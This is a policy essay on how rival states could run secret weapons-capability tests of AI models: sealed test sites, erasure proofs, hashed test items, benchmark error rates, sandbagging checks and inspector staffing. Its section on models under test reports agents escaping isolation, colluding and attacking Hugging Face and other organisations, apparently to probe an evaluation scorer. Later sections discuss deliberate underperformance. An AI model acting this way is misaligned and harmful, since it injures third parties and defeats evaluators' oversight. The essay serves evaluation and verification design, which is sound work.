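**The developer's own data centre** would suit B because its weights would stay on site. Inspectors could also confirm more easily that the custodian is testing the right model, by comparing the file under test with the one serving customers nearby. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that data-centre inspections need the consent of the state under suspicion, which may see them as intrusive and a threat to its sovereignty. B would also own the building, wiring and machine. The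 custodian could withhold the key to the test items until the enclave produced a valid attestation, but this would not help if B could extract secrets from the chip.

Deletion would also be difficult, because the custodian would want to remove any drive that had held test items, and B would refuse because the drive might also hold weights. Destroying the drives on site would satisfy both, but it would not reveal a copy made during the test, so A would have to treat every item used there as known to B. This site therefore suits items whose exposure A can accept, such as a public set or questions near the end of their useful life.

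**A neutral state's facility** removes B's advantage as host. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a "mutually verified data center" that could check computations without revealing private data, and they consider putting it on neutral ground. The neutral state would have to let the weights and items through customs unopened, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for inspectors' samples.

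A neutral host may have no stake in the result but still have much to gain from stealing the AI and nuclear secrets held at the site. Unlike the two countries that keep smallpox virus, it might not already have what it was guarding, since it could lack both a leading AI model and a nuclear weapons programme. Giving its officials access to nuclear items would also raise the objection that kept Iraq's full declaration from the Security Council's elected members. The host should therefore supply land, electricity and legal protection, and keep its own staff out of the test rooms.

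If the host ran the machine as a cloud company would, B would depend almost entirely on the enclave. After the test, the enclave would discard its keys and leave only an encrypted file, which is good evidence of deletion if the chip works as promised. But the chip would come from A's country and sit in a building the host controlled, so B would have to believe that A and the host would not cooperate. The host's intelligence ties could matter more than its official neutrality.

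**A jointly guarded cluster** reduces this dependence on the chip, because a compromised chip can't send anything out of a building with no outside connection. It could still store data from the test, so the hardware must never leave the building. It might also corrupt the answers, but the custodian could check for this by repeating part of the test on chips from the other side's manufacturers. The scores should be close, though the answers would not match word for word, because GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

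Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind, which both sides can physically secure, among the infrastructure that states would need to build. A test cluster could be very small because it only has to run a finished model, whereas Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with overseeing thousands of chips over several months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if secure chips are scarce at first, states could reserve them for testing finished models.

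Of the three designs, rivals seem most likely to accept this one, preferably on neutral ground so that neither side's guards are on home territory. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within five years if they made a serious effort. A test site is a much smaller project and might take less time.

### Running a test in a sealed building

A test at the jointly guarded site could go as follows:

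1. A and B choose at random which chips from a batch to take apart and which to install. Each side writes down a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them together, and the total determines the choice. Neither can steer it, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's.

2. Engineers from both sides inspect the room and seal the machines. Guards from both sides control the door, and nobody takes in a phone or any other device that could transmit or record.

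3. B's staff carry in the encrypted weights. The custodian's staff carry in the encrypted items and keep the answer key on a separate machine.

4. Each enters its own key on the spot. An enclave remains useful here as a second barrier, so that the custodian's staff can't copy the weights during the test.

5. The custodian runs the test, marks the answers inside the building and prints a short report.

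6. Both sides read the report at the door to check that it contains only what they agreed to release. Everything else stays inside.

The report in step 5 is printed because a wire would put the test items at much greater risk than the model's weights. Gloria Z notes that a cable's bandwidth physically limits how much it can leak, whatever the software does. If each item, with its answer and marking guide, takes up 5 kilobytes, a test of 150 items is 6 million bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, are 8 trillion bits. Over a line limited to 100 bits per second, stealing the weights would take about 2,500 years, but stealing the whole test would take under 17 hours.

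If the site did need a line, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to monitor it. The design uses a gateway that removes places where data could hide in ordinary network traffic and records a hash of everything that passes. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so each side can examine the signal with its own equipment and neither has to trust the other's processor. The two sides generate random numbers through a joint procedure like the one in step 1. An inspector can later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them. If the data-centre operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

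Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for large data centres that serve customers. They estimate that a fully used cluster there could still leak tens of megabits per second, hidden in the text its models write. At 10 megabits per second, leaking all 150 items would take less than a second, and leaking the weights would take about nine days. This is another reason not to use the developer's ordinary data centre. The gateway also gives no protection if data can leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring of the building to others, though it would be most of the guards' work at a test site.

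Sealing the building makes it harder to know that B brought the right model, a difficulty Scher and Thiergart raise about any mutually trusted data centre. The custodian could record the model's hash and its answers to some harmless questions, then ask the released version the same questions. Similar answers would be weak evidence, because B could have removed dangerous knowledge from the test copy and changed nothing else. Provable inference, which shows that an answer came from a particular set of weights, may provide better evidence. The AViD summary describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, and reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Inspectors would still have to visit the place where a secret government model runs.

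### Showing that nothing was kept

As with Libya's drawings, nobody can rule out a copy elsewhere, but A and B can check whether a particular machine still holds one. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to use proofs of memory erasure to help establish what a data centre is doing. A and B could use such proofs at the end of a test.

In a simple version, the checker fills the machine's whole memory with random numbers and then asks for blocks from random places. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that had secretly kept 1% of its old contents would have no room for about 1% of the new ones. Each request would have about a 1% chance of hitting a missing block, so 300 requests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing the gap. The machine must have no outside connection it could use to fetch the missing blocks, which is easier to guarantee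 in a sealed building.

An erasure test works only for memory that the checker knows about. Extra storage for 1,000 gigabytes of weights would be difficult to hide in a machine that both sides have inspected. But the 150 items take up only 750 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph, and could fit on a tiny undeclared chip. Passing the test is therefore fairly good evidence that B's weights are gone, but poor evidence that A's items are. Any machine that has held items should stay under joint guard until both sides watch its destruction.

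The custodian could make this cheaper by using machines without disks, because working memory loses its contents when the power is off. It could then reuse the GPUs for later tests in the same building and destroy only the drives that carried the files in. If the states decided to keep transcripts for appeals, the custodian would store them on an encrypted drive in a safe in the building, and unlocking the drive would require keys from both sides. The custodian would delete the transcripts only after the appeals period ended.

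### What fits inside a sealed machine

The machine's security features may slow the test by more than Trask and colleagues' figure of under 5%. Schambach and colleagues measured a small model on one NVIDIA H200 GPU and found that protected mode reduced its speed by 35% to 63%. The loss was smallest when the machine handled many requests at once. Even a 63% loss of speed would be only a nuisance for a test of a few hundred questions.

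Most elicitation can also be done in a guarded room, and some kinds are easier there than through a remote enclave. Scher and Thiergart note that good tests may require further training of the model or access to its internals, which are hard to specify in code that both sides approve beforehand. They suggest that inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre might handle such tests better. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that questions and answers alone cannot reliably reveal suppressed capabilities or hazardous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove properly.

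Some tasks that require tools can also run inside the test site. A model can write and run programs, or search a stored library of scientific papers. It can't search the live internet, so the test may understate what a user with internet access could achieve. The custodian could reduce this gap by updating the library before each test, though it could never store everything a patient user might find.

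Trials with human novices do not suit such a site. Suppose 20% of beginners can complete a task without the model, and a trial must detect a rise to 40% with it. By the usual statistical standards, the trial needs about 80 people with the model and 80 without. All 160 would leave knowing the tasks, and the 80 who used the model would also remember whatever it had taught them. No test can confirm that people have forgotten what they learned, and neither state is likely to let 160 beginners learn its weapons experts' questions. Laboratory work is even harder to include because it needs equipment, materials, safety permits and often weeks of practice.

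The custodian could ask beginners to write plans for harmless substitute tasks, which would reveal less but make the results less informative. B could instead run laboratory trials at home while custodian staff watch, but A would have to decide how far to trust results from B's own volunteers and laboratory. A sealed test therefore gives better evidence of what information a model can provide than of whether a beginner could use it.

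### When the model under test attacks somebody

The dangers described so far come from people, but in 2026 models under test also caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

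On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Several of the year's incidents involved the same outside contractor, Irregular.

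These were tests of hacking, and a chemistry or biology test can give the model far fewer tools. But a custodian would be testing the most capable models with their safeguards off, and those models would still have their hacking skills during a biology test. According to the AViD summary, Anthropic has said that its Mythos model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system, so a model under test might find one in the operating system on the custodian's machines.

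Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require the chip to keep measuring the software throughout the test, not only at the start. Even then, the enclave would not stop a model that left the software alone and misused an existing connection. Removing the connection is more reliable, because then no configuration mistake can let the model reach a real organisation.

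METR's finding about the scorer should especially concern a custodian, because its marking system holds secret reference answers as well as scoring rules. A model trying to do well on a test, or to find out how testers judge it, could have a reason to attack that system even if nobody told it to. The answer key should therefore be on a machine the model cannot reach. Staff could carry transcripts from the test machine to the marking machine and return no scores until the test is over. This rules out tasks that give the model a score after each attempt, unless the custodian writes a separate, harmless scorer for them.

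A custodian that served many developers could also repeat a contractor's mistake with all its clients. It should give each developer's model its own machines, load only the items for that day's test, and keep the main item bank in another building. Copies of the same model could use shared storage to pass messages, so they should have it only if the test requires it. Someone outside the team that set up the test should check the arrangement before the model starts.

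An accident could still halt all testing. Anthropic suspended external tests of its models' hacking skills after its own incidents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the custodian had to do the same, a state expecting a bad result would welcome the delay, and its rival might suspect it of causing the accident. The agreement should specify which tests stop after an accident, who investigates, and how soon testing resumes. A second site with separate equipment would let the other tests continue in the meantime.

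## Who would write the questions, and how could states check them unseen?

A test kept secret in a sealed building can still be a bad test. If A has chosen its questions to embarrass B, or someone has made mistakes in the answer key, the machine will still produce a score. In ordinary AI research, outsiders find such faults by reading the questions. A and B can't read each other's questions, so they need another way to judge them.

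### Three sources of questions

Each state could send the custodian sealed questions written by its own weapons experts, who know things that outside writers don't. Nuclear questions may have to come from them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used public set of weapons-related questions, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not nuclear weapons. B would learn nothing from A's questions if they stayed sealed, though the custodian's markers would learn what worries A's experts.

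In the imagined test, the custodian leaves out everything B's experts contributed, so B's model answers only questions from A and the custodian's staff. If A wanted B's model to look dangerous, it could send questions that any biology student can answer, or marking guides that reward vague answers. If the custodian used the same questions on A's own models, A would want them to be so hard that every model failed.

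A could also rig the test through its choice of items, which is harder to see. Suppose A's experts write 2,000 sound items and try them on an open-weight model from B, which gets 60% right. They send the custodian 400 items, half picked at random and half picked because B's model got them right. That model would score 80% on the test, although reviewers would find no fault in any item. B's unreleased model would also gain, though by less, because models from one company tend to share strengths.

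Language can bias a test in the other direction. A model trained mainly on Chinese text may do poorly on an English question that it could answer well in Chinese, which would make it look safer than it is.

The custodian's own experts could write the items instead. Two computational biologists led the design of the 30 scenarios in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biology test, using language models as assistants, and another expert reviewed them. The custodian's experts would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous. *DRYLAB-Bench* takes its eight risk categories from the Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO, two American executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Most rivals would accept the first two sources, but a Chinese or Russian writer would probably object to the others.

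Questions can also come from laboratory records, which are harder to rig. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to 96 published procedures during real experiments. The scientists made those changes before anyone planned a test, so a biased custodian could still choose which records to use but could not invent them.

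A party that pays for the custodian's questions can gain access to them. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those problems and can see all of them, along with the solutions to all but a reserved set of 50. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

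A public base of questions such as WMDP reveals nothing new, because its writers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Its 4,157 questions cost over $200,000, or about $50 each, and anyone can check them. But B can train its model to pass or fail a public test, so public questions can't show whether a closed model is dangerous. They also cover some subjects thinly. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In the newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne argues that AI developers use biology as a stand-in for chemistry and so undertest chemical risks.

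| Source of items | What it reveals | How someone could rig it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed items from each state | A state's worries, to the custodian's staff | Easy or very hard questions, loose marking guides, selection against the rival's models |
| The custodian's experts | Nothing to either state, unless staff leak | A partisan writer or a paymaster with access |
| A public base | Nothing new | Training the model on the questions, or training it to fail them |

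A question bank drawn from several sources seems best. Public questions would give the states a common standard for comparison, the custodian's staff would write most of the secret questions, and the states would submit sealed questions that nobody else could write. The test report should score each source separately, because both states would want an explanation if B's model did far better on A's questions than on the custodian's.

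### Honest test writers make many mistakes

FrontierMath resembles a custodian's item bank because most of its problems are unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and experts reviewed every problem. At the benchmark's launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

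In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The error rate estimated at launch was too low by a factor of about eight, even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

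SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, had a more thorough review at the start. Three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any faults they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In most of the faulty problems, the automatic check either required details that a correct solution didn't need or tested features that the question didn't mention.

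The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole test. They found errors in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, which is still a lot for a test that had passed triple review. Nobody audited the problems they did not choose.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. The reviewers passed only 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain because they could not settle whether those were valid. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

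Most of these errors therefore made models look weaker than they were. A custodian that made similar errors in a weapons-related test would tend to pass dangerous models, even if both states had acted in good faith. Zhai and his co-authors, who work for the Chinese company Alibaba, could audit an American test because its questions were public. An outside team could audit a secret question bank only if the custodian gave it access.

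### Sealing items and opening a sample

A can commit itself to a set of items without showing them. For each item it publishes

c = H(m, r)

where m is a file with the question, reference answer and marking guide, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) gives the two properties that such a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that c tells B nothing about m, and binding, so that A cannot later produce a different m that fits the same c. Without r, B could find an item by hashing guesses.

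A and B then choose some of the sealed items at random, using the same kind of joint draw that would choose chips at the test site. A hands over m and r for those items. B's engineers check that the hashes match, and B's scientists look for wrong answers, trick wording and loose marking guides.

Suppose A seals N items, b of them are bad, and B opens k. The probability that B sees none of the bad ones is

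P(miss) = C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top line counts the samples that contain only good items and the bottom line counts all possible samples. The result is close to (1 − k/N)^b. For 400 sealed items it gives:

| Bad items | Most they could move the score | Chance of missing all, 40 opened | Chance of missing all, 80 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
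| 5 | 1.25 points | 59% | 33% |
| 20 | 5 points | 11.5% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 15 points | 0.1% | under one in a million |

Opening a sample of the questions is likely to miss a few bad ones, but a few do little harm. It would almost certainly reveal large-scale cheating.

A can't use an item in the test once B has opened it, because B has read it and may train on it. Opening 80 therefore uses up a fifth of A's items. The check uses up a smaller share of a larger batch, because the chance of missing every bad item depends mainly on how many items B opens and what share of the batch is bad. If A sealed 3,000 items and 150 were bad (the same 5%), opening 80 would miss every bad item only 1.6% of the time and would use up less than 3% of the batch.

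The custodian can still use opened items to check whether a state has trained on them. Suppose B's next model gets 55% of the sealed items right and 90% of the 40 opened ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance would very rarely produce such a gap, so B has probably trained on the opened items.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every bad item they open, and the SWE-bench reviewers missed some. If inspectors spot only half, the chance of missing all 20 rises from 11.5% to about 35% with 40 items opened, and from 1% to about 12% with 80. Honest mistakes can also look like cheating. Twenty bad items in 400 is the one-in-20 error rate that Epoch first measured, so an honest A would have about two bad items in a sample of 40. The states should agree beforehand how many faults to tolerate. They should also check whether the faults mostly favour one side, since honest mistakes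 seldom all do.

American secrecy law would probably forbid opening a nuclear item to a rival. Opening items also doesn't reveal whether A rigged the test by choosing which items to include, because each item it chose is sound on its own.

### Checks that show the rival nothing

A machine can find some faults without any outsider reading the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the custodian can show a model only the answer options and check whether it still picks the right one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with WMDP's biology questions and dropped 405 of the 1,273, or 32%, because three models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, which is one likely reason. With four options, about 25% would be expected by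 chance.

Models can also find wrong answer keys. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for answers that differed from the official one. They found a strong link between a model's confidence and an error in the question or key. A custodian could do this with open-weight models on its own machines, and have its experts recheck every item where capable models confidently gave the same unofficial answer. This is probably the best defence against false reassurance, and it would have been much less effective two years ago, when models were less knowledgeable.

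Reference models can reveal rigging by selection. These are fixed open-weight models of known ability, some from each country, that the custodian runs on every new batch of items. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives examples of ordinary gaps between models. On WMDP's biology questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder scored 83.2%. On chemistry, they scored 73.3% and 65.9%. In the selection example, B's open model rose from 60% to 80%, while a model from A or a third country would have stayed near 60%. With 400 items, luck alone seldom produces a gap of more than about seven points between two equal models, so a 20-point gap would need an explanation.

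A could get around this by testing its items on the reference models before sending them, so the custodian should draw the reference models from a longer list after A has sealed the items. The custodian should also run a sample of items in both languages, since a much better score in one language shows where a translation has failed. Reference models help less with very hard items, because a tilt can't be detected if every open model scores close to zero.

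Both states can check the custodian's work with the same models. They download the weights, run the public questions themselves and compare their scores with the custodian's. A difference beyond the margin of error means somebody has set up the test badly, and the states can argue about it openly because the weights and questions are public.

Human panels are still needed to check the science. Two panels of the custodian's experts could each answer every new item without seeing the key, and an item would enter the bank only if both panels' answers matched the key. Bricman's hashing scheme already includes such a cross-check for questions with short answers. Answering items should work better than reading and approving them, as the SWE-bench reviewers did, because it is easy to approve a plausible wrong answer. Many items will fail. For one of the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks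 of Open-Weight LLMs*, biologists submitted more than 100 laboratory procedures and OpenAI kept 52. With three questions on each, that made 156 questions, about enough for one test of the size imagined here.

Markers also need checking, because knowing whose model they are marking may sway them. A custodian could copy an experiment in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), in which seven models from American, Chinese, French and Indian developers scored the same answers twice, once without names and once knowing which model had written each answer. The difference between the two scores measures the bias. To stop anyone from changing a mark after learning the name, markers could commit to their marks before the names are revealed, as the examiner does in the university-style exam described in *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015).

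### Good questions and misleading scores

Even a question bank with no faulty items would give a wrong result if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI announced o3-mini with two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch got 11% in its own run. In the discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter from Epoch guessed that the higher score came from a mix of extra computing power, tools and repeated attempts, and doubted that the public could reproduce it. The developer could thus score more than twice as high with the same model as a skilled outsider could. A custodian can look for such a gap by running public questions on B's model and comparing the result with the best score B has published.

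Refusals are the simplest form of weak elicitation. On one set of long-form biology questions, human experts scored about 20% and OpenAI's released models scored about 0% because they always refused to answer. A reader who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the models knew nothing.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a method psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On 150 questions with four options each, pure guessing gets 37 or 38 right on average, and a score of 26 or lower would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. Someone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But the small models told to do badly in the study did not score below chance. One of them, Llama-3-8B, favoured certain answer positions, whatever the question. A check for that pattern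 would have caught it, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the spread of answers of a model that didn't know the material. The below-chance test also doesn't work on free-text questions, because there is no fixed set of options from which to calculate a guessing score.

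The custodian could also compare a model's score on weapons-related items with its score on ordinary biology. Reference models would show how the two scores are usually related, so a model that did very well on ordinary biology but very badly on the weapons-related items would stand out. A model may also show this pattern because its developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and it really lacks the knowledge. Research cited in *Below-Chance Blindness* has recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model, which may help distinguish hidden knowledge from real ignorance. Because detection methods remain immature, a custodian should report how thoroughly it searched and what it found, but not certify that a model has no dangerous knowledge.

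B might also submit a model that differs from the one in use. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best. B could instead submit its least knowledgeable version. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the submitted model's hash with that of the released model. This prevents the substitution for public models, but the hash covers only the weights. The same weights can do more once B adds web search or specialised biology software, so the agreement should also list the tools that come with the product.

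Answering questions is different from helping somebody make a weapon. Two trials published in February 2026 show the difference, both using models from around mid-2025.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience problems to solve on a computer, sometimes for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

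In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 separate steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

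The two results are compatible. Models gave novices much better answers, but that was not enough for people with no hands-on experience of the work. When participants asked which DNA pieces to order, the models often gave wrong sequences. A high score on a custodian's test is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks, at least for novices and for models from that period. Current models may help more. The low completion rates also mean the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

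*BioTIER* (2026) notes that trials with people are too expensive, slow and ethically difficult to replace tests of the models themselves. The custodian could learn more from the few trials that take place if researchers ran them with open-weight models, because it could then test the same models on its secret items. If a model that scored 60% on those items had made no difference to how people performed in a laboratory, the states would have some idea what a score of 60% meant for the next model.

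### When to retire an item

Test questions stop being useful even if nobody leaks them, because models improve until they all answer the same ones correctly. LAB-Bench, the general biology set, came out in 2024, and by April 2026 its makers had a harder successor. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models were 26% to 46% less accurate on it than on the original. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after its release.

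Leaks shorten an item's life further. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce solutions or exact details from some SWE-bench problems, which were drawn from public code. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. A secret question bank avoids this if its writers are careful. Writers under strict non-disclosure rules produced the prompts in the 2026 enclave pilot, and even the working groups behind the benchmark had limited access to those prompts.

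A custodian should retire an item when someone outside its staff has read it, when every strong reference model answers it correctly, or when a model shows signs of having memorized it. It should also retire an item with an error, even a repairable one, if the error came to light in a dispute that both states followed. The reserve has to be large. If a bank of 3,000 items lost a third of them each year and half of all drafts failed review, the writers would need to produce 2,000 drafts a year. At WMDP's $50 a question, those drafts would cost about $100,000, but questions that draw on years of laboratory experience would cost far more.

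Replacing items also makes scores harder to compare over time. If B's model scored 50% last year and its successor scores 40% on new items, the successor may know less or the items may be harder. The custodian can tell by running the same fixed reference models on both sets. If their scores also drop by ten points, the new items are harder and the successor probably knows about as much as the earlier model. Some new items will be too easy or too hard, and the custodian should adjust the pass mark by a formula that both states have accepted in advance, because any change not agreed beforehand would look like a favour to one of them.

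Retired items can't go straight into the public base. A question that every model can answer no longer measures anything, but someone might still learn from its marking guide how to do something dangerous. Once its experts have checked each item, the custodian could release the harmless ones for training and practice rounds. It could keep the rest locked up until the appeals period ends, then destroy them.

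## Who would work there?

A custodian would need chemists and biologists who know where weapons work usually goes wrong, and AI specialists who can elicit a model's full knowledge. Most of these people work for national defence laboratories, specialist biosecurity groups or AI companies. A chemist from Livermore could mark a Chinese model's answers very well, but China would distrust the marks. China might more easily accept a university chemist from a small country, but that chemist could miss an error that a weapons laboratory chemist would spot.

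AI companies are recruiting from the same small group of weapons experts that a custodian would need. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, with at least five years' experience in defence against them. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. Sofi notes that people with this background used to work for defence ministries, national laboratories or international bodies. A custodian would have to compete for them, probably while offering lower salaries, and might then have to keep some of them away from tests of a former employer's models.

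### How states hire and refuse inspectors

The staff regulations in OPCW (2018) require every employee to swear to serve only the organisation and take no instructions from any government. Staff need permission to accept pay, gifts or honours from a government, and must report any attempt to make them disloyal. They may keep their "national sentiments" if they are tactful about them. The Director-General can hire only citizens of member states and must put competence and integrity first, while recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible.

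Another OPCW rule bars staff from having a financial interest in a business they could use their position to favour. This would matter more for a custodian than in chemistry, because people who leave AI companies often own shares in them. Staff should have to sell any such shares before they see a test item.

States also have a say in who inspects them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities and experience of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to refuse anyone, without giving a reason, and silence counts as acceptance. It can also object later, but that objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the OPCW has told a state that an inspection is coming, the state can't remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

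The IAEA's standard agreement with states is slightly more favourable to the inspected side, because the agency needs the state's consent for each inspector. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else, and its Board considers repeated refusals that would impede inspections.

In an AI test, both states would want the right to refuse staff, because state A would care who reads its test items and state B would care who tests its model. Suppose the custodian has 40 staff, A refuses ten of them and B refuses a different ten. Only 20 could then work on a test that used A's items on B's model. B would also be tempted to refuse the staff who are best at elicitation. The founding agreement should therefore limit how many people each state can refuse, and copy the Convention's rule against removing anyone once a test is due.

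### Seven years, with exceptions

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation". A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and most staff must leave after seven. A limit like this stops anyone from becoming indispensable and opens posts to more nationalities, but it also forces out people who have just become good at the job.

Member states have repeatedly made exceptions to the OPCW's tenure policy. One, for verification and inspection work, ran until April 2016, according to the OPCW. A decision in OPCW (2022) dealt with rehiring former inspectors. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the policy might make the organisation less effective, and the states let the Director-General keep as many as ten people for up to three extra years. Since March 2025, former staff have been able to return for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away, with no more than 20 in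 post at once. OPCW (2025) sets a review of this arrangement for 2027.

Another drawback of a short limit on service is that more people who had read a custodian's secret items would move to other jobs. With 40 posts, about 114 people would leave over 20 years if each served seven years, but only 40 would leave if each served 20 years.

High turnover also makes record-keeping more important. The IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. The inspectors have all retired and many have died, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. A custodian that lost its working notes could not explain to a state why it had marked an old test as it did.

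The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each employee to sign a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends, and the general duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation itself accepts no liability for breaches by staff. These penalties would probably not deter a former employee from giving test items to his own government, because that government would have to help punish him.

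### Who may know how a nuclear weapon works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Article I forbids them to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the treaty's other members to seek or receive such help. These rules complicate a role for the IAEA, whose inspectors typically come from more than 100 non-nuclear states and have no security clearance. The agency's statute also rules out spreading weapon designs.

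The agency has therefore relied on a few specialists from nuclear-armed states, including Kelley, an American weapon engineer. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, the IAEA happened to have Kelley on its payroll. Checking the claims about the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field. A decade later he and a French weapon engineer examined Libya's drawings.

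Iraq required far more people. Nearly all the American inspectors on the IAEA's team came from intelligence units of the US Energy Department. From 1992 to 2004, one of the team's two deputy leaders was always on loan from an American national laboratory and belonged to the US intelligence community. Before the inspectors entered Iraq, Western intelligence officers briefed them in Bahrain and told some of the Americans and British much more than they told the others. The United States also offered a nuclear emergency team with several hundred people on call. The inspectors did not use it, partly because a large all-American team would not have been credible.

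These experts on loan still had duties to their own governments. In Libya, secrecy rules prevented the two engineers from confirming or denying that the drawings were accurate, so they reported only that the parts were arranged in a way consistent with a nuclear weapon. Such rules would be a serious problem for a custodian, because marking an answer "right" confirms it. An American expert might recognise a correct answer about weapon design but be forbidden to mark it.

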